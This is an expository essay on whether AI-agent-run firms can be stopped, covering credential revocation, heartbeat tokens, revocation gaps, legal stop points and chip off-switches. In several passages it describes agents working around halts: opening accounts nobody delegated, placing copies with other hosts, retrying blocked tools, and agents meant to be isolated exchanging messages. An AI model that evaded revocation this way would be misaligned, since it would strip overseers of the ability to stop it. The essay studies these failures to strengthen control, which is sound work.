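# Can an organization run by AI agents act on its own and still be stopped by humans?

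## What it means for an agent-run organization to be autonomous and revocable

An agent-run organization is a firm or other body in which AI agents make and carry out the daily decisions. The agents can look for customers, sign up for services, pay bills and hire people or other agents without a person approving each step. People still register the company and open its bank account, and other businesses supply its computing and can stop supplying it. Whether these people and businesses could take away the organization's power depends partly on software and markets and partly on what is meant by "agent", "autonomous" and "revocable", since each word covers several different things.

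### The model and the program

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model together with "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces more text. The scaffolding is an ordinary program that sends the model its instructions and the state of the task, then reads the output. When the output calls for an action, such as running a command or paying an invoice, the program performs it and feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats.

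The legal scholar Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that a person can stop an agent whatever its model outputs, because that output has no effect until a program executes it. When a model is asked to send an email, it only outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account does the sending. Output that resists shutdown also does nothing until a program executes it. A person can therefore stop the program by revoking a credential (a password, key or token that lets an agent use an account or service), closing an account or cutting a connection.

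This holds only if the agent cannot reach those controls. If the program has permission to rent servers and create new keys, it will do so when the model requests them. Perez therefore emphasizes what the program may do and who controls its permissions. A halt also stops only the program it targets, so a copy running on another machine under another key will continue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a legal registry of agents, defines "AI agent" broadly enough to include copies, agents created by other agents, and several agents acting together. That breadth is useful for an organization, since an order naming only one of forty agents might leave the business running.

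### Degrees of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It illustrates them with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it, while a consultant only comments on the agent's plan and drafts. The agent contacts an approver when it needs a password or a sign-off. An observer can read the activity logs, but their only control over the work is an emergency off-switch.

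Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action, while a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day has a good deal. An owner can therefore lower an agent's autonomy without changing the model, by having the program wait for a human. Under their definition, the "user" may be another AI agent, which matters more for organizations than for single assistants. In a firm of many agents, a junior agent might seek approval all day and get it from a senior one, so each agent would look well supervised though no human had approved anything. So it makes sense to measure operational autonomy for the whole firm, as its ability to plan and act over long periods without human approval of each step.

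That definition allows for an off-switch. Feng and colleagues include one in their highest level of autonomy, and the top of Perez's scale is for systems that run continuously, subject only to a human override. Disagreement begins with a stronger kind of autonomy, in which the organization also controls its own means of support.

### Formal and effective revocability

Revoking a credential or legal authority makes it invalid before it expires. An organization is formally revocable if some human has the right, on paper, to withdraw its power. It is effectively revocable if a human who decided to withdraw that power would succeed in time and without unacceptable losses.

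An organization can easily have the formal power to revoke an agent without being able to stop it in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an organization that keeps legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but finds intervention increasingly hard because it has no workable alternative to the service the system provides. Delay can also make a right to revoke ineffective. The registry that Blycha and colleagues propose would log the time between when an agent's authority legally ends and when its software stops, which is a fair measure of the gap between formal and effective revocation. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". That seems right, because a contract clause that lets the owner terminate an agent doesn't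 show whether termination would take a minute or a month.

A government can also stop an AI system without a law designed for that purpose. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access returned only on July 1. As Perez points out, no American law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system; the government had used export controls. The order worked, but every business that ran on those models lost access to them, even if nobody had a complaint against it.

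Effective revocability concerns what would happen if a human decided to stop the organization, and leaves open whether any human would. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related distinction between technical and institutional control. Technical control means that someone can actually monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to do so.

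### A web-design firm with forty agents

Suppose 40 AI agents run a small web-design business. Some find clients, others design and build the pages, and a few answer support requests and keep the books. All 40 use models from one provider, and their programs run in one cloud account. The business operates through a registered company and has a bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. One human sponsor is accountable for the agents and can end their access, but doesn't approve individual jobs. The business takes in $12,000 a month and spends $9,000.

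The company is there because software cannot sign contracts in its own right. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) notes that AI systems cannot be legal persons under current law, and proposes that a European limited company serve as the legal subject for a unit that an AI system directs.

Each thing the firm depends on is a possible stop point, where somebody can halt its operation. Stop points vary widely in how quickly they take effect.

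| What the firm needs | Who can withdraw it | Does work halt at once? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The model provider, or the sponsor as account holder | Yes | Programs, data and money; instructions already issued may still go through |
| Cloud hosting | The cloud company, or the sponsor as account holder | Yes | Money and the model account; the programs can restart elsewhere from a copy |
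| A credential for one tool, such as email | The service concerned, or the sponsor | No | Every other tool, and perhaps a substitute for the lost one |
| Bank account | The bank, or a court | No | The wallet, and services until a bill goes unpaid |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Whoever holds its key | No | The bank account |
| Company registration | The state, or the company's owners | No | The running software |
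| Human sponsor | The sponsor, by leaving | No | Everything, until someone asks who is responsible |

Model access and hosting are the only two things whose withdrawal alone would stop all 40 agents immediately, and only because the firm has one model provider and one host. With a second model provider on standby, losing the first would only interrupt the agents' work. The two withdrawals also stop different things. When the provider cuts off the model, Perez observes, the program keeps running, and the requests it has already sent to tools stay under way. When the host shuts down the server, the model stays available to its other users, and the program can start again on another machine. To restart, the web-design firm would need a copy of the programs, an account that somebody is paying for, and a person or machine to start them. None of the 40 agents could do this while they were all down.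 But if one of them had placed a running copy with another host the week before, the cloud company's shutdown would not stop the firm completely.

In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND on the same contrast. A kill switch is any mechanism meant to halt a running AI system on command. Vermeer considers a local one technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but calls a global one almost impossible. The firm as described is the easier, local case. It does not own the chips and power supply beneath its cloud account, and these could become stop points too. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests to Hall that each data-center chip might need a message from the authorities every minute to keep working.

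Withdrawing one tool is a much weaker control. An agent that loses its email account may try again, switch to a web form or send the message through another service. It need not be malicious to do this, because its designers built it to find other routes. Revoking every credential at once would stop the firm, but no single outside company issues them all. The sponsor might be able to revoke them all with a complete list.

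Cutting off the firm's money stops it slowly. The surplus is $3,000 a month, so the firm needs three months to save one month's costs. If it paid out none of the surplus for a year, it would hold $36,000, enough to cover four months without income. If the bank freezes the account, the agents can keep designing websites until a supplier goes unpaid and cuts them off. The freeze has less effect if part of the savings is in the cryptocurrency wallet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversible payment and the ability to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification among the characteristic features of cryptocurrency. A court couldn't order a bank to freeze such a wallet, because no bank controls it. The firm's suppliers would still have to accept cryptocurrency, or someone would have to change it into dollars.

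Whether the company itself can be revoked is open to argument. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporation that would hold an AI agent's assets, and counts dissolving that corporation as a genuine shutdown even if the weights, the model's trained parameters, still exist somewhere. The test is precise and a court can apply it, but it assumes that whatever the agents rely on belongs to the corporation and is lost when the corporation dissolves. If the state struck the web-design company off the register, its clients would lose their contracting party and the bank would eventually close the account, but the 40 programs would keep building pages until someone cut off the hosting.

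The sponsor is the oddest entry in the table because the same person can be the firm's strongest stop point or no stop point at all, and the organization chart would look the same in either case. A sponsor who acts can halt the whole business in a few minutes by closing the model account and the cloud account, provided that both are in the sponsor's name and the agents do not hold the administrator's password. If the sponsor instead resigns, loses interest or dies, the cloud company will keep charging the account and the agents will keep working.

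### What a stop leaves behind

Suppose the sponsor closes the cloud account after the agents have emailed prices to a dozen prospects, changed the checkout page of a client's shop, paid a freelance photographer and ordered a year of stock images. Closing the account undoes none of this. NIST limits its inquiry to agents that can make "persistent changes outside" their own system, and asks developers how far they have got with undoing or rolling back unwanted actions. Perez says more bluntly that no interruption, at any point in the system, can undo messages sent, payments placed or records changed, and that pending actions may still go ahead afterward.

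How much a person can repair afterwards depends on what the agents did. The sponsor can restore the client's checkout page from a backup and may persuade the bank to recall a transfer, but cannot reverse a payment from the wallet. A prospect who accepts one of the emailed prices on Wednesday may hold the company to it, even though nobody is left to do the work. Stopping the agents carelessly can add to the damage, since cutting the power may destroy the logs of what they did.

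A late stop therefore prevents less harm than an early one, even when both succeed completely. Sienicki and Sienicki note that stopping the source may prevent further damage but leave earlier consequences in place. The firm spends about $300 a day, so a day's delay costs little if the agents are only wasting money. But if one of them is sending fraudulent invoices to other companies' customers, the firm's budget doesn't limit the harm.

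### Four views and the facts that divide them

Writers on this problem hold four views. Blycha and colleagues argue that revocable credentials are enough, because once an agent's registered authority ends, the software of the parties it deals with will refuse its credentials, whether or not the agent cooperates. Perez thinks no single revocation is enough, and wants the capacity to stop an agent at several separate points, with laws that specify who must maintain that capacity and who may use it. Others hold that humans could not recall a self-sovereign agent, meaning one that pays for its own operation and can move or copy itself without a human sponsor. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets out how such an agent would work, and *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that buy computing from their own wallets, with responsibility spread over many parties, none of whom can stop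 them. The fourth view is that full autonomy and the power to revoke are incompatible, so designers must give up one of them.

Much of this disagreement depends on factual questions. How long would the web-design firm last after losing its host, bank and accounts, and could it replace them before its money ran out? How soon would anyone notice that it was doing harm and trace the harm to it? In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were. Would the agents accept a stop or work around it? Would the sponsor close the accounts of a business that clears $3,000 a month?

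## The view that revocable credentials keep an autonomous organization under control

On this view, humans can let agents run a business and still be able to stop them, because everything the agents do depends on access that somebody else has granted and can revoke. The web-design firm's email agent, for example, can write to whomever it likes without asking anyone, but only while the email service accepts its token. Whoever granted the access can revoke it without predicting what the agent will do or getting it to agree to stop.

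The view has supporters among security engineers, standards writers and lawyers. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues argue in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that training an AI not to attempt harm can work only some of the time, whereas an agent without permission to spend money cannot spend it however hard it tries. Deochake (2026) proposes a way to cut off a whole hierarchy of agents within seconds in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*. Blycha and colleagues, writing from a legal perspective, point out that employers have always controlled large workforces by giving people limited authority. The person responsible decides in advance what the agents may do, and software applies that decision to each act faster than any human reviewer could.

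Proponents of this view claim that when agents behave badly, a human can end their access, and that how long this takes depends on the engineering. None of them thinks that credentials make agents behave well.

### How authority passes down a chain

Whether an owner can revoke one agent's access depends on how the agent got it. Bucci and colleagues imagine a nightclub that admits anyone who knows a member's secret code. A member who tells a friend the code can't later shut the friend out without changing it, and the club can't tell which of them came in. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation. In delegation, as they define it, each person's access can be revoked and traced separately. An owner who pastes one master password into the settings of 40 agents is allowing impersonation, because the owner can't shut out one agent without changing the password for all of them, or tell from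 the password which agent used it.

A firm that delegates properly starts from a root authority, normally the human sponsor. The sponsor might give a lead agent a credential that covers email, hosting and payments of up to $500 a day. The lead agent could then give the bookkeeping agent a narrower credential that only lets it read bank statements. Engineers call this narrowing attenuation, and it means that no agent can pass on more authority than it holds. When the bookkeeping agent asks for a statement, the bank's software checks every grant back to the sponsor. If the bookkeeping agent misuses its access, the sponsor can trace the misuse to the lead agent's grant, and the lead agent's records show which agent received it.

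Bucci and colleagues think it backfires to forbid agents to delegate at all, because an agent that needs help can share its credentials or pass another agent's requests along as its own. The work still gets done, but it is logged under the wrong agent.

Access can end by expiry or by revocation. Expiry needs no decision or message, because the credential carries its own end time. Revocation lets a human end access sooner, but the cancellation has to reach the service that checks the credential. The issuer can publish a list of cancelled credentials, or the service can check with the issuer each time. Deochake puts the usual life of an access token at 15 to 60 minutes under OAuth, the common standard for letting one program use an account on another service. News of a cancelled certificate can take hours or days to spread. A July 2026 draft at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards,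 describes short lifetimes as a way to limit the damage from a leaked key. But an agent that must renew its credential every five minutes will stop working within five minutes if the renewal service fails.

When a parent's credential ends, those derived from it should end too. This is called cascading revocation. *AIAM-1* (2026), a draft specification from a small initiative called AEGIS, requires it to reach every level of the chain. The specification also requires a kill switch that takes effect everywhere within 60 seconds and blocks any action that an agent has submitted but no service has yet carried out.

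Cascading revocation is harder when an agent gets its authority from more than one other agent. *VERA* (2026) considers an agent authorized by both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. If the billing agent can no longer be trusted, the agent should lose only the authority that the billing agent granted. Ordinary certificate revocation cannot do this because it cancels the whole credential, so *VERA* instead revokes the single link between two agents.

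Standards for agents are still mostly drafts. Bucci and colleagues' report is at the pre-draft stage, and AEGIS has deferred revocation between organizations to its next version. Engineers can already build a good deal from existing parts. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that keeps each agent's key in secure hardware, where a revocation by the company's login service destroys it. But Blycha and colleagues observe that no digital identity framework yet verifies an AI agent or ties its conduct to the authority of the person behind it.

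### Access that lapses unless renewed

Deochake starts with the example of a coding assistant that has sent out 50 sub-agents to patch a company's software. The assistant begins to introduce security flaws, and the operator shuts it down. But the sub-agents hold one-hour tokens, so they keep publishing bad code until the tokens expire. Deochake calls these sub-agents zombie agents.

The proposed remedy, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, removes the need to tell anybody that the assistant is dead. While it runs, a parent agent regularly signs a short message, the heartbeat, that carries the number of the current time period. A sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat to every request, along with its own signature. The service that receives the request then checks four things:

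- the heartbeat is recent enough
- the parent's key signed it
- the sub-agent's credential belongs to that parent
- the sub-agent signed this particular request

The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key to check a heartbeat. Once the parent stops, it sends no more heartbeats, and every descendant loses access when the last one expires.

Deochake proves a limit on how long that takes:

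Wz ≤ Wmax + Δh + ε

Here Wz is the longest time a sub-agent can keep its access after its parent is revoked, Wmax is the greatest age at which services accept a heartbeat, Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. Δh is included because services count time in whole heartbeat periods. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, a heartbeat from the period that begins at noon passes the check until 12:00:40. The sub-agents therefore have nearly 40 seconds left if the parent dies just after noon, and 31 seconds if it dies at 12:00:09. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds at these settings. A service whose clock ran 30 seconds slow allowed access for 70 seconds.

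In a trial with shorter settings, five GPT-4o-mini workers were making continuous tool calls when Deochake killed the agent directing them. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in 45 seconds, and the tokens were still valid for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. In a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels, killing the top one cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. In another trial, a worker had instructions to ignore authentication errors and carry on. It tried ten times, and the check refused every attempt. These were small trials in a sandbox, but the last one matters most for this view because the worker's own inclinations made no difference to whether it could act.

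The bound holds only if the parent's signing key stays secret. Someone who steals the key can keep producing heartbeats, and then the only remedy is to message every service, which Deochake set out to avoid. The design therefore keeps the key in secure hardware. If the lead agent's program sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, that shows only that the program is running, not that anyone has renewed consent. In an agent-run firm, the heartbeats would continue for years after the last human stopped paying attention, unless the firm's root credential required a person to act periodically.

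### Businesses that refuse to deal

Blycha and colleagues apply the same idea to dealings between companies. Their proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), includes a registry that would tie each agent to an identified legal person. Each participating business would run a program, the "legal interlock", that checks an agent's authority before any transaction. When the sponsor revokes an agent, the system would notify those programs. A program that doesn't receive the notice would stop accepting the agent's credential when the credential's validity period ends, so that period sets the longest possible delay, much as Wmax does for heartbeats.

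An agent that kept running after its sponsor revoked its credentials would accomplish little. The web-design firm's agents could still draft pages and write invoices, but they could not buy images, take on a client or move money through any business that checked their credentials.

AULA also addresses who pays for what happens during the delay, which no token can settle. An agent acts for a principal, which can be a person or a company. At common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorized remains bound, even after revoking that authority, to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. A photographer who accepts a booking a minute after the revocation could still demand payment from the company. Blycha and colleagues would have the parties agree beforehand that a recorded revocation counts as notice. They accept that making it count between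 strangers with no such contract would take legislation.

All this is still a proposal. Blycha and colleagues describe their statements about which failures it would prevent as design claims, and plan to report simulation results later.

### What a company can buy today

Okta, which manages logins for businesses, put its product for AI agents on general sale on April 30, 2026. In its announcement, the company promised that if an agent strays from its task, Okta "can instantly revoke all access tokens". But as of mid-2026, its support page described a slower, manual kill switch. An administrator had to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issued its tokens. The agent could then get no new tokens, but those it already held stayed valid until they expired, unless the administrator also revoked them.

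Violations and odd behavior did not trigger the switch automatically. Okta advised customers who wanted a near-immediate response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for their staff, and said it planned to add automatic triggers. Anthony (2026), in *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions*, later reported that a new Okta gateway monitors agents' actions and decides in real time whether to authorize them. Such a gateway can refuse an agent's next action without waiting for its token to expire.

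### Counting the actions

If each of the web-design firm's 40 agents takes ten actions a minute, the firm takes 400 actions a minute. After something goes wrong, it takes another 400 for every minute spent noticing the problem, deciding what to do and waiting for access to lapse. The table shows the case where all 40 agents are misbehaving and all their tokens were fresh when the sponsor acted. The one-minute heartbeat means a total window of one minute, such as a heartbeat every 15 seconds with a maximum age of 45 seconds.

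| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Access lapses | Total | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens, a person decides | 10 min | 30 min | 60 min | 100 min | 40,000 |
| Five-minute tokens, a person decides | 10 min | 30 min | 5 min | 45 min | 18,000 |
| One-minute heartbeat, a person decides | 10 min | 30 min | 1 min | 41 min | 16,400 |
| One-minute heartbeat, automatic trigger | 10 min | none | 1 min | 11 min | 4,400 |

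Moving from one-hour to five-minute tokens prevents 22,000 actions, and any competent administrator can do it now. Adding the heartbeat prevents only 1,600 more, and removing the person from the decision prevents another 12,000. Of the 4,400 actions that remain, 4,000 happen before anyone or anything has noticed a problem, and no credential can shorten that delay. Deochake likewise says that the protocol doesn't detect misbehavior and that total exposure is the detection time plus the window.

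Ten minutes is also optimistic. Verik Editorial's *The Revocation Horizon* recounts a theft of access tokens from the AI company Context.ai in February 2026. In April, the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed that an intruder had used the stolen tokens to get into its systems. Anyone with the right permissions could have cancelled the tokens in those two months, but nobody knew of a reason to.

An automatic trigger will sometimes stop the firm when nothing is wrong. At $12,000 a month, the firm earns about $17 an hour, so a false alarm that halts it for an afternoon costs less than $100 in sales and might annoy a client. That seems acceptable for web design. A firm that dispatched ambulances would need a person in the loop and would have to accept the extra 12,000 actions.

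The number of actions is a poor measure of harm, since most actions in a web-design firm just save a file, while a single bank transfer could empty the account. Limiting what a credential allows therefore helps as much as limiting how long it lasts. If the only payment credential allows $500 a day, the agents cannot send out more than $500 in a day through that account, even if they take 18,000 actions and however long the sponsor takes to decide.

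### When the revocation does not take hold

The arithmetic assumes that access ends when the window closes. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested a case where it didn't. They ran eight gateways, the programs that stand between agents and tools, and gave each a stored copy of the agent's permission. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways and revoked the permission. The receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it looked complete to the sender. The four disconnected gateways still carried out all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total.

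That share, just under half, reflects how the researchers divided the calls, not how often such failures occur. The experiment showed that an acknowledgment doesn't prove access has ended. A second test used a live agent that could choose its next step. When every gateway had received the revocation, they denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the revocation reached the receivers but not all the gateways, the agent got 344 calls through and made 145 changes to files and databases.

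Liu and colleagues note that no protocol can get new information to a gateway while it is cut off from the network. Bucci and colleagues concede the same point when they list revocability among the properties of good delegation, "modulo network partitions". Heartbeats are a fair answer, because a gateway that checks the age of the last heartbeat will refuse the agent once it is too old, even if no revocation notice arrives. This works only if the gateway checks at every request. An email service that checks only at login and keeps the session open all day would defeat a 40-second window.

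Revoking a token may not stop work that a service has already accepted. Suppose an agent schedules a newsletter on Thursday to go to a client's 5,000 customers on Friday. The sponsor revokes the agent's token on Thursday night, but the email service still sends the newsletter because it checked the token when it accepted the order and does not check again. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list other things that can outlast a token, including queued jobs, reservations and other credentials the agent obtained with it. In their tests, neither a cancellation request alone nor revocation at the root alone stopped a scheduled action. The action failed once the service due to perform it had its own block in place.

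Their remedy is to have each service confirm that it has installed such a block and accounted for everything it had already accepted. If a confirmation is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer does not change it to a success. This seems the right standard, though it covers only services that have joined the scheme. The block also has to sit outside the program that runs the agent. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six widely used agent frameworks and found that none reliably prevented further actions.

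### Cutting off less than everything

Even a successful revocation can do damage. If the sponsor cuts off all 40 agents while they are moving a client's shop to a new server, the shop may be offline until somebody finishes the job by hand. Heartbeats add a risk of accidental stops, since a service can't distinguish a dead parent from a broken network. Deochake admits that a healthy group of agents would freeze after 40 seconds without heartbeats, and that this is unacceptable for critical work. Occasional losses matter much less. In a simulation where one heartbeat in ten went missing, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Issuing some heartbeats in advance cut that to 0.01%, but it also lets agents keep their access for longer after a real shutdown.

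A switch that stops everything is also a target for attackers. AEGIS warns that anyone who gains control of it can shut down a legitimate business, and suggests that a senior person confirm its use. That confirmation adds time to the human decision, which is already the longest step in the table once tokens are short-lived.

The usual answer is to restrict an agent by degrees. Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, reports that the software company ServiceNow adjusts containment to the risk and to the business process the agent supports. Blycha and colleagues would likewise narrow an agent's authority where ending that authority would cause serious loss. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) also considers restricting an agent whose own credential is valid when something has gone wrong with an agent above it in the chain. For example, if the lead agent starts behaving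 strangely, the bookkeeping agent could lose the ability to make payments but keep its access to the accounts.

People are also readier to act when they can restrict permissions in steps. A sponsor who would hesitate for half an hour before closing the business might immediately suspend payments over $100, and software could do it without a human decision, because a mistake would do little harm. But someone has to guess which permission is allowing the harm. Suspending payments won't stop an agent from emailing clients' passwords to a stranger. Blycha and colleagues also note that even a partial restriction, if mistaken, may put the company in breach of a contract it could otherwise have kept.

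### Access that the sponsor never lent

The objections so far concern delay and cost, and better engineering can reduce both. A more serious objection is that some of the organization's access may not come from a lender who can revoke it.

An agent with a payment card and an email address can open accounts. Say the web-design firm's support agent, after a few outages, signs up with a second email service and pays from the firm's revenue. Nobody delegated that account to the agent, so it isn't part of any delegation chain. When the sponsor revokes the root credential, all 40 agents lose their delegated authority, but the second account still works. AEGIS requires that an agent keep any grant it obtained independently when it loses its delegated authority.

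The rule makes sense for the case its designers had in mind, as Zhu and Wang show. Two companies may share one agent, each authorizing part of its work. If the first withdraws, deleting the agent would also stop the second's legitimate work. Zhu and Wang would let the agent continue, provided that the second company authorizes all of its remaining work. But under the same rule, an organization with a second backer would keep running after the first withdraws, and the system would count that as correct behavior.

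A defender can answer that the second account is revocable too, because the email service that issued it can close it. The same is true of nearly everything a firm uses. Defenders can therefore still claim that each piece of access is revocable, but not that one person can end everything with a single act at the root, as the view had seemed to imply. Several companies must each learn of the problem, agree that it is one, and close the right account, and the sponsor may not know which companies they are.

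Copies raise the same difficulty. *Agent Authenticator*'s hardware keys stop a copied program from taking the original's credential. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) would assign authority to a whole population of agents, so that an agent gains nothing by splitting in two. Under AULA, a copy made outside the rules has no credential, and every participating business turns it away. These measures limit what a copy can do within the system, but Blycha and colleagues say that none of their mechanisms prevents someone from running a copy of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on hardware outside the system.

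How much such a copy could achieve depends on who would deal with it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has no effect among businesses that don't check credentials, and that a participant with means and motive can work outside it. Today a supplier that skips the check saves itself some trouble and makes a sale, so some will skip it. They propose that governments make registration a condition of taking part in the economy, which would change the incentive for any supplier within reach of the law. Even then, which businesses comply matters more than how many. The web-design firm needs a host, a model and a way to be paid. If one hosting company, one model provider and one payment service still dealt with a revoked agent, refusals from a thousand stock-image sites would barely inconvenience the firm.

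## The view that stopping requires several independent points backed by law

Perez would legally require the businesses that an agent-run firm cannot do without, such as its host and its model provider, to be able to stop an agent. Several of them would have this duty in case one fails. On this view, a kill switch is an institution as well as a device, because somebody must have the right to use it, be able to tell when to use it, and actually do so.

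A working stop button may be useless if nobody thinks to press it, as an accident in the Boston-area subway showed. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. There was a marked stop button beside him, but riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to push the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, though two accidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference.

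### Four questions about any stop

Perez asks four questions about a stop: what people can physically halt and at what risk, who has the authority to halt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. The answers get more complicated from one technology to the next.

| | Escalator | Process plant | Railway | Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a stop involves | One button, usually safe | A fixed sequence, since an abrupt halt can cause an accident | Brakes, alarms and signals that affect other trains | Several sites, and agents that may work around a halt |
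| Who may stop it | Anyone present | Trained operators, regulators, courts | Passengers raise alarms; drivers and controllers decide | Developer, user business and infrastructure company, each for its own part |
| What evidence is needed | A visible danger | Readings past a set limit | Signals defined in rule books | Mostly the company's own judgment, which the system may mislead |
| Whose knowledge counts | Everybody's | Certified experts' | Passengers' and staff's | Split among developer, user business and customers |

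Suppose the bookkeeping agent at the web-design firm starts sending false invoices. A customer who receives one would be the first to know. The cloud company could stop the agent within a minute, and the sponsor has the right to order it to do so. Knowledge, ability and authority are split among three parties, and they have no obligation to talk to one another. Perez considers this mismatch the central problem with agentic AI.

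The older technologies also offer some solutions. In a chemical plant, the person who sees the danger is often not the person allowed to shut the plant down. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California authorized every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge to order one. An agent-run firm could give similar authority to its clients, who currently can only complain to a support agent.

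Whoever issues a stop command needs confirmation that it was received. On modern trains, for example, an alarm pulled between stations reaches the driver but doesn't apply the brakes, because passengers can leave more safely at the next platform. At Holland Park in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw nothing happen, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers. A sponsor who revokes an agent and gets no reply is similarly unable to tell whether the command worked.

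No earlier technology could act to prevent people from stopping it, though. A train resists stopping only through momentum, whereas an agent may find out how its operators would stop it and get around them. Perez concludes that stopping an agent has to depend on controls it cannot alter, disable or circumvent, and that neither instructions nor training can reliably provide this.

### Several sites, and when that helps

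Perez counts at least six sites where somebody can halt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. The July intrusion at Hugging Face revealed another, a shared store of software components through which some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Closing such a channel is an attractive way to stop an agent-run organization because it would break up the agents' coordination. Each agent could still carry on alone, so somebody would also have to act at the other sites.

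Adding stop points makes a stop more reliable only if a halt at any one of them is enough. Suppose each attempt to cut off a supplier succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others. The web-design firm has one model provider and one host, and losing either halts all its agents, so trying both succeeds 99% of the time. If the firm instead had ten interchangeable providers and ten interchangeable hosts, stopping it would require cutting off all ten providers or all ten hosts, which would succeed only about 58% of the time. The stop points also need to be independent. If the same sponsor has to give both orders and is asleep, the second stop point adds nothing.

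Perez therefore wants the law to require that whoever controls a site can stop agents there and will do so when ordered, though somebody else may have the authority to give the order. In an emergency, a public agency could order hosting companies, model hosts and the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt a particular activity to prevent serious, imminent harm. The agency would have to give reasons, disturb other customers as little as possible, and set the conditions for restarting the activity. The order would expire after a short time unless the agency renewed it.

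The parties would also agree on an interruption plan before anyone deployed the agents. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". Voluntary cooperation alone is a weak substitute for such a plan. Security companies and domain registries formed a coalition to contain the Conficker worm, which began spreading across the internet in November 2008, but one participant said the coalition could not force members to do anything because they would leave.

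A plan made before deployment lists only the suppliers the organization has at that time. If the agents later sign up with another service, that service isn't bound by the plan and may never hear of the order to stop. The registry that Blycha and colleagues propose could reach it, but only if the law requires suppliers to check credentials. The credential view and Perez's view therefore depend on each other more than they seem to.

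Perez also plans for stops that fail, because nothing stopped the system in about four out of five AI incidents Perez studied. Equipment that an agent controls, such as an oven, would have a manual switch that anyone in the room could use, even a child with no account. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep up a minimum service while their AI was off, enough to triage patients, authorize payments or supply water. The supervising agency would need to be able to work without the systems it might order stopped. These fallbacks make stopping an agent less disruptive, though they don't stop it themselves. For example, a hospital that can triage on paper could turn off an agent it would otherwise have to keep running.

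### Chips that need permission to run

Software on a server normally runs until somebody stops it, but engineers could build chips that stop unless somebody lets them continue. One version is the keep-alive message that Nitzberg suggests sending to each data-center chip every minute. Perez cites several others. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, published a proposal by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for a security module that would tie a chip's operation to a license key that someone would have to renew periodically. In 2025 James Petrie and Aarne described built-in software that would need occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) also puts the control in the hardware.

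The principle is much older than computers. When a train stalled on London's Metropolitan Railway in 1898, its crew laid a detonator, a small explosive charge, on the track behind it. The railway's rules required a driver who ran over the detonator to stop and, if no further signal came, to treat the silence as a danger signal.

Choosing the renewal interval involves the same compromise as with heartbeats, but the stakes are higher. A renewal service that works 99.99% of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year. If chips needed a message every minute, nearly all of that downtime would idle every data center that depends on the service. With a 30-day license, nobody would notice an hour's outage, but a chip might run for another month after the regulator refused to renew its license. A regulator could shorten the interval for only the largest data centers, where a delay does the most damage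 and engineers are on hand to handle failures.

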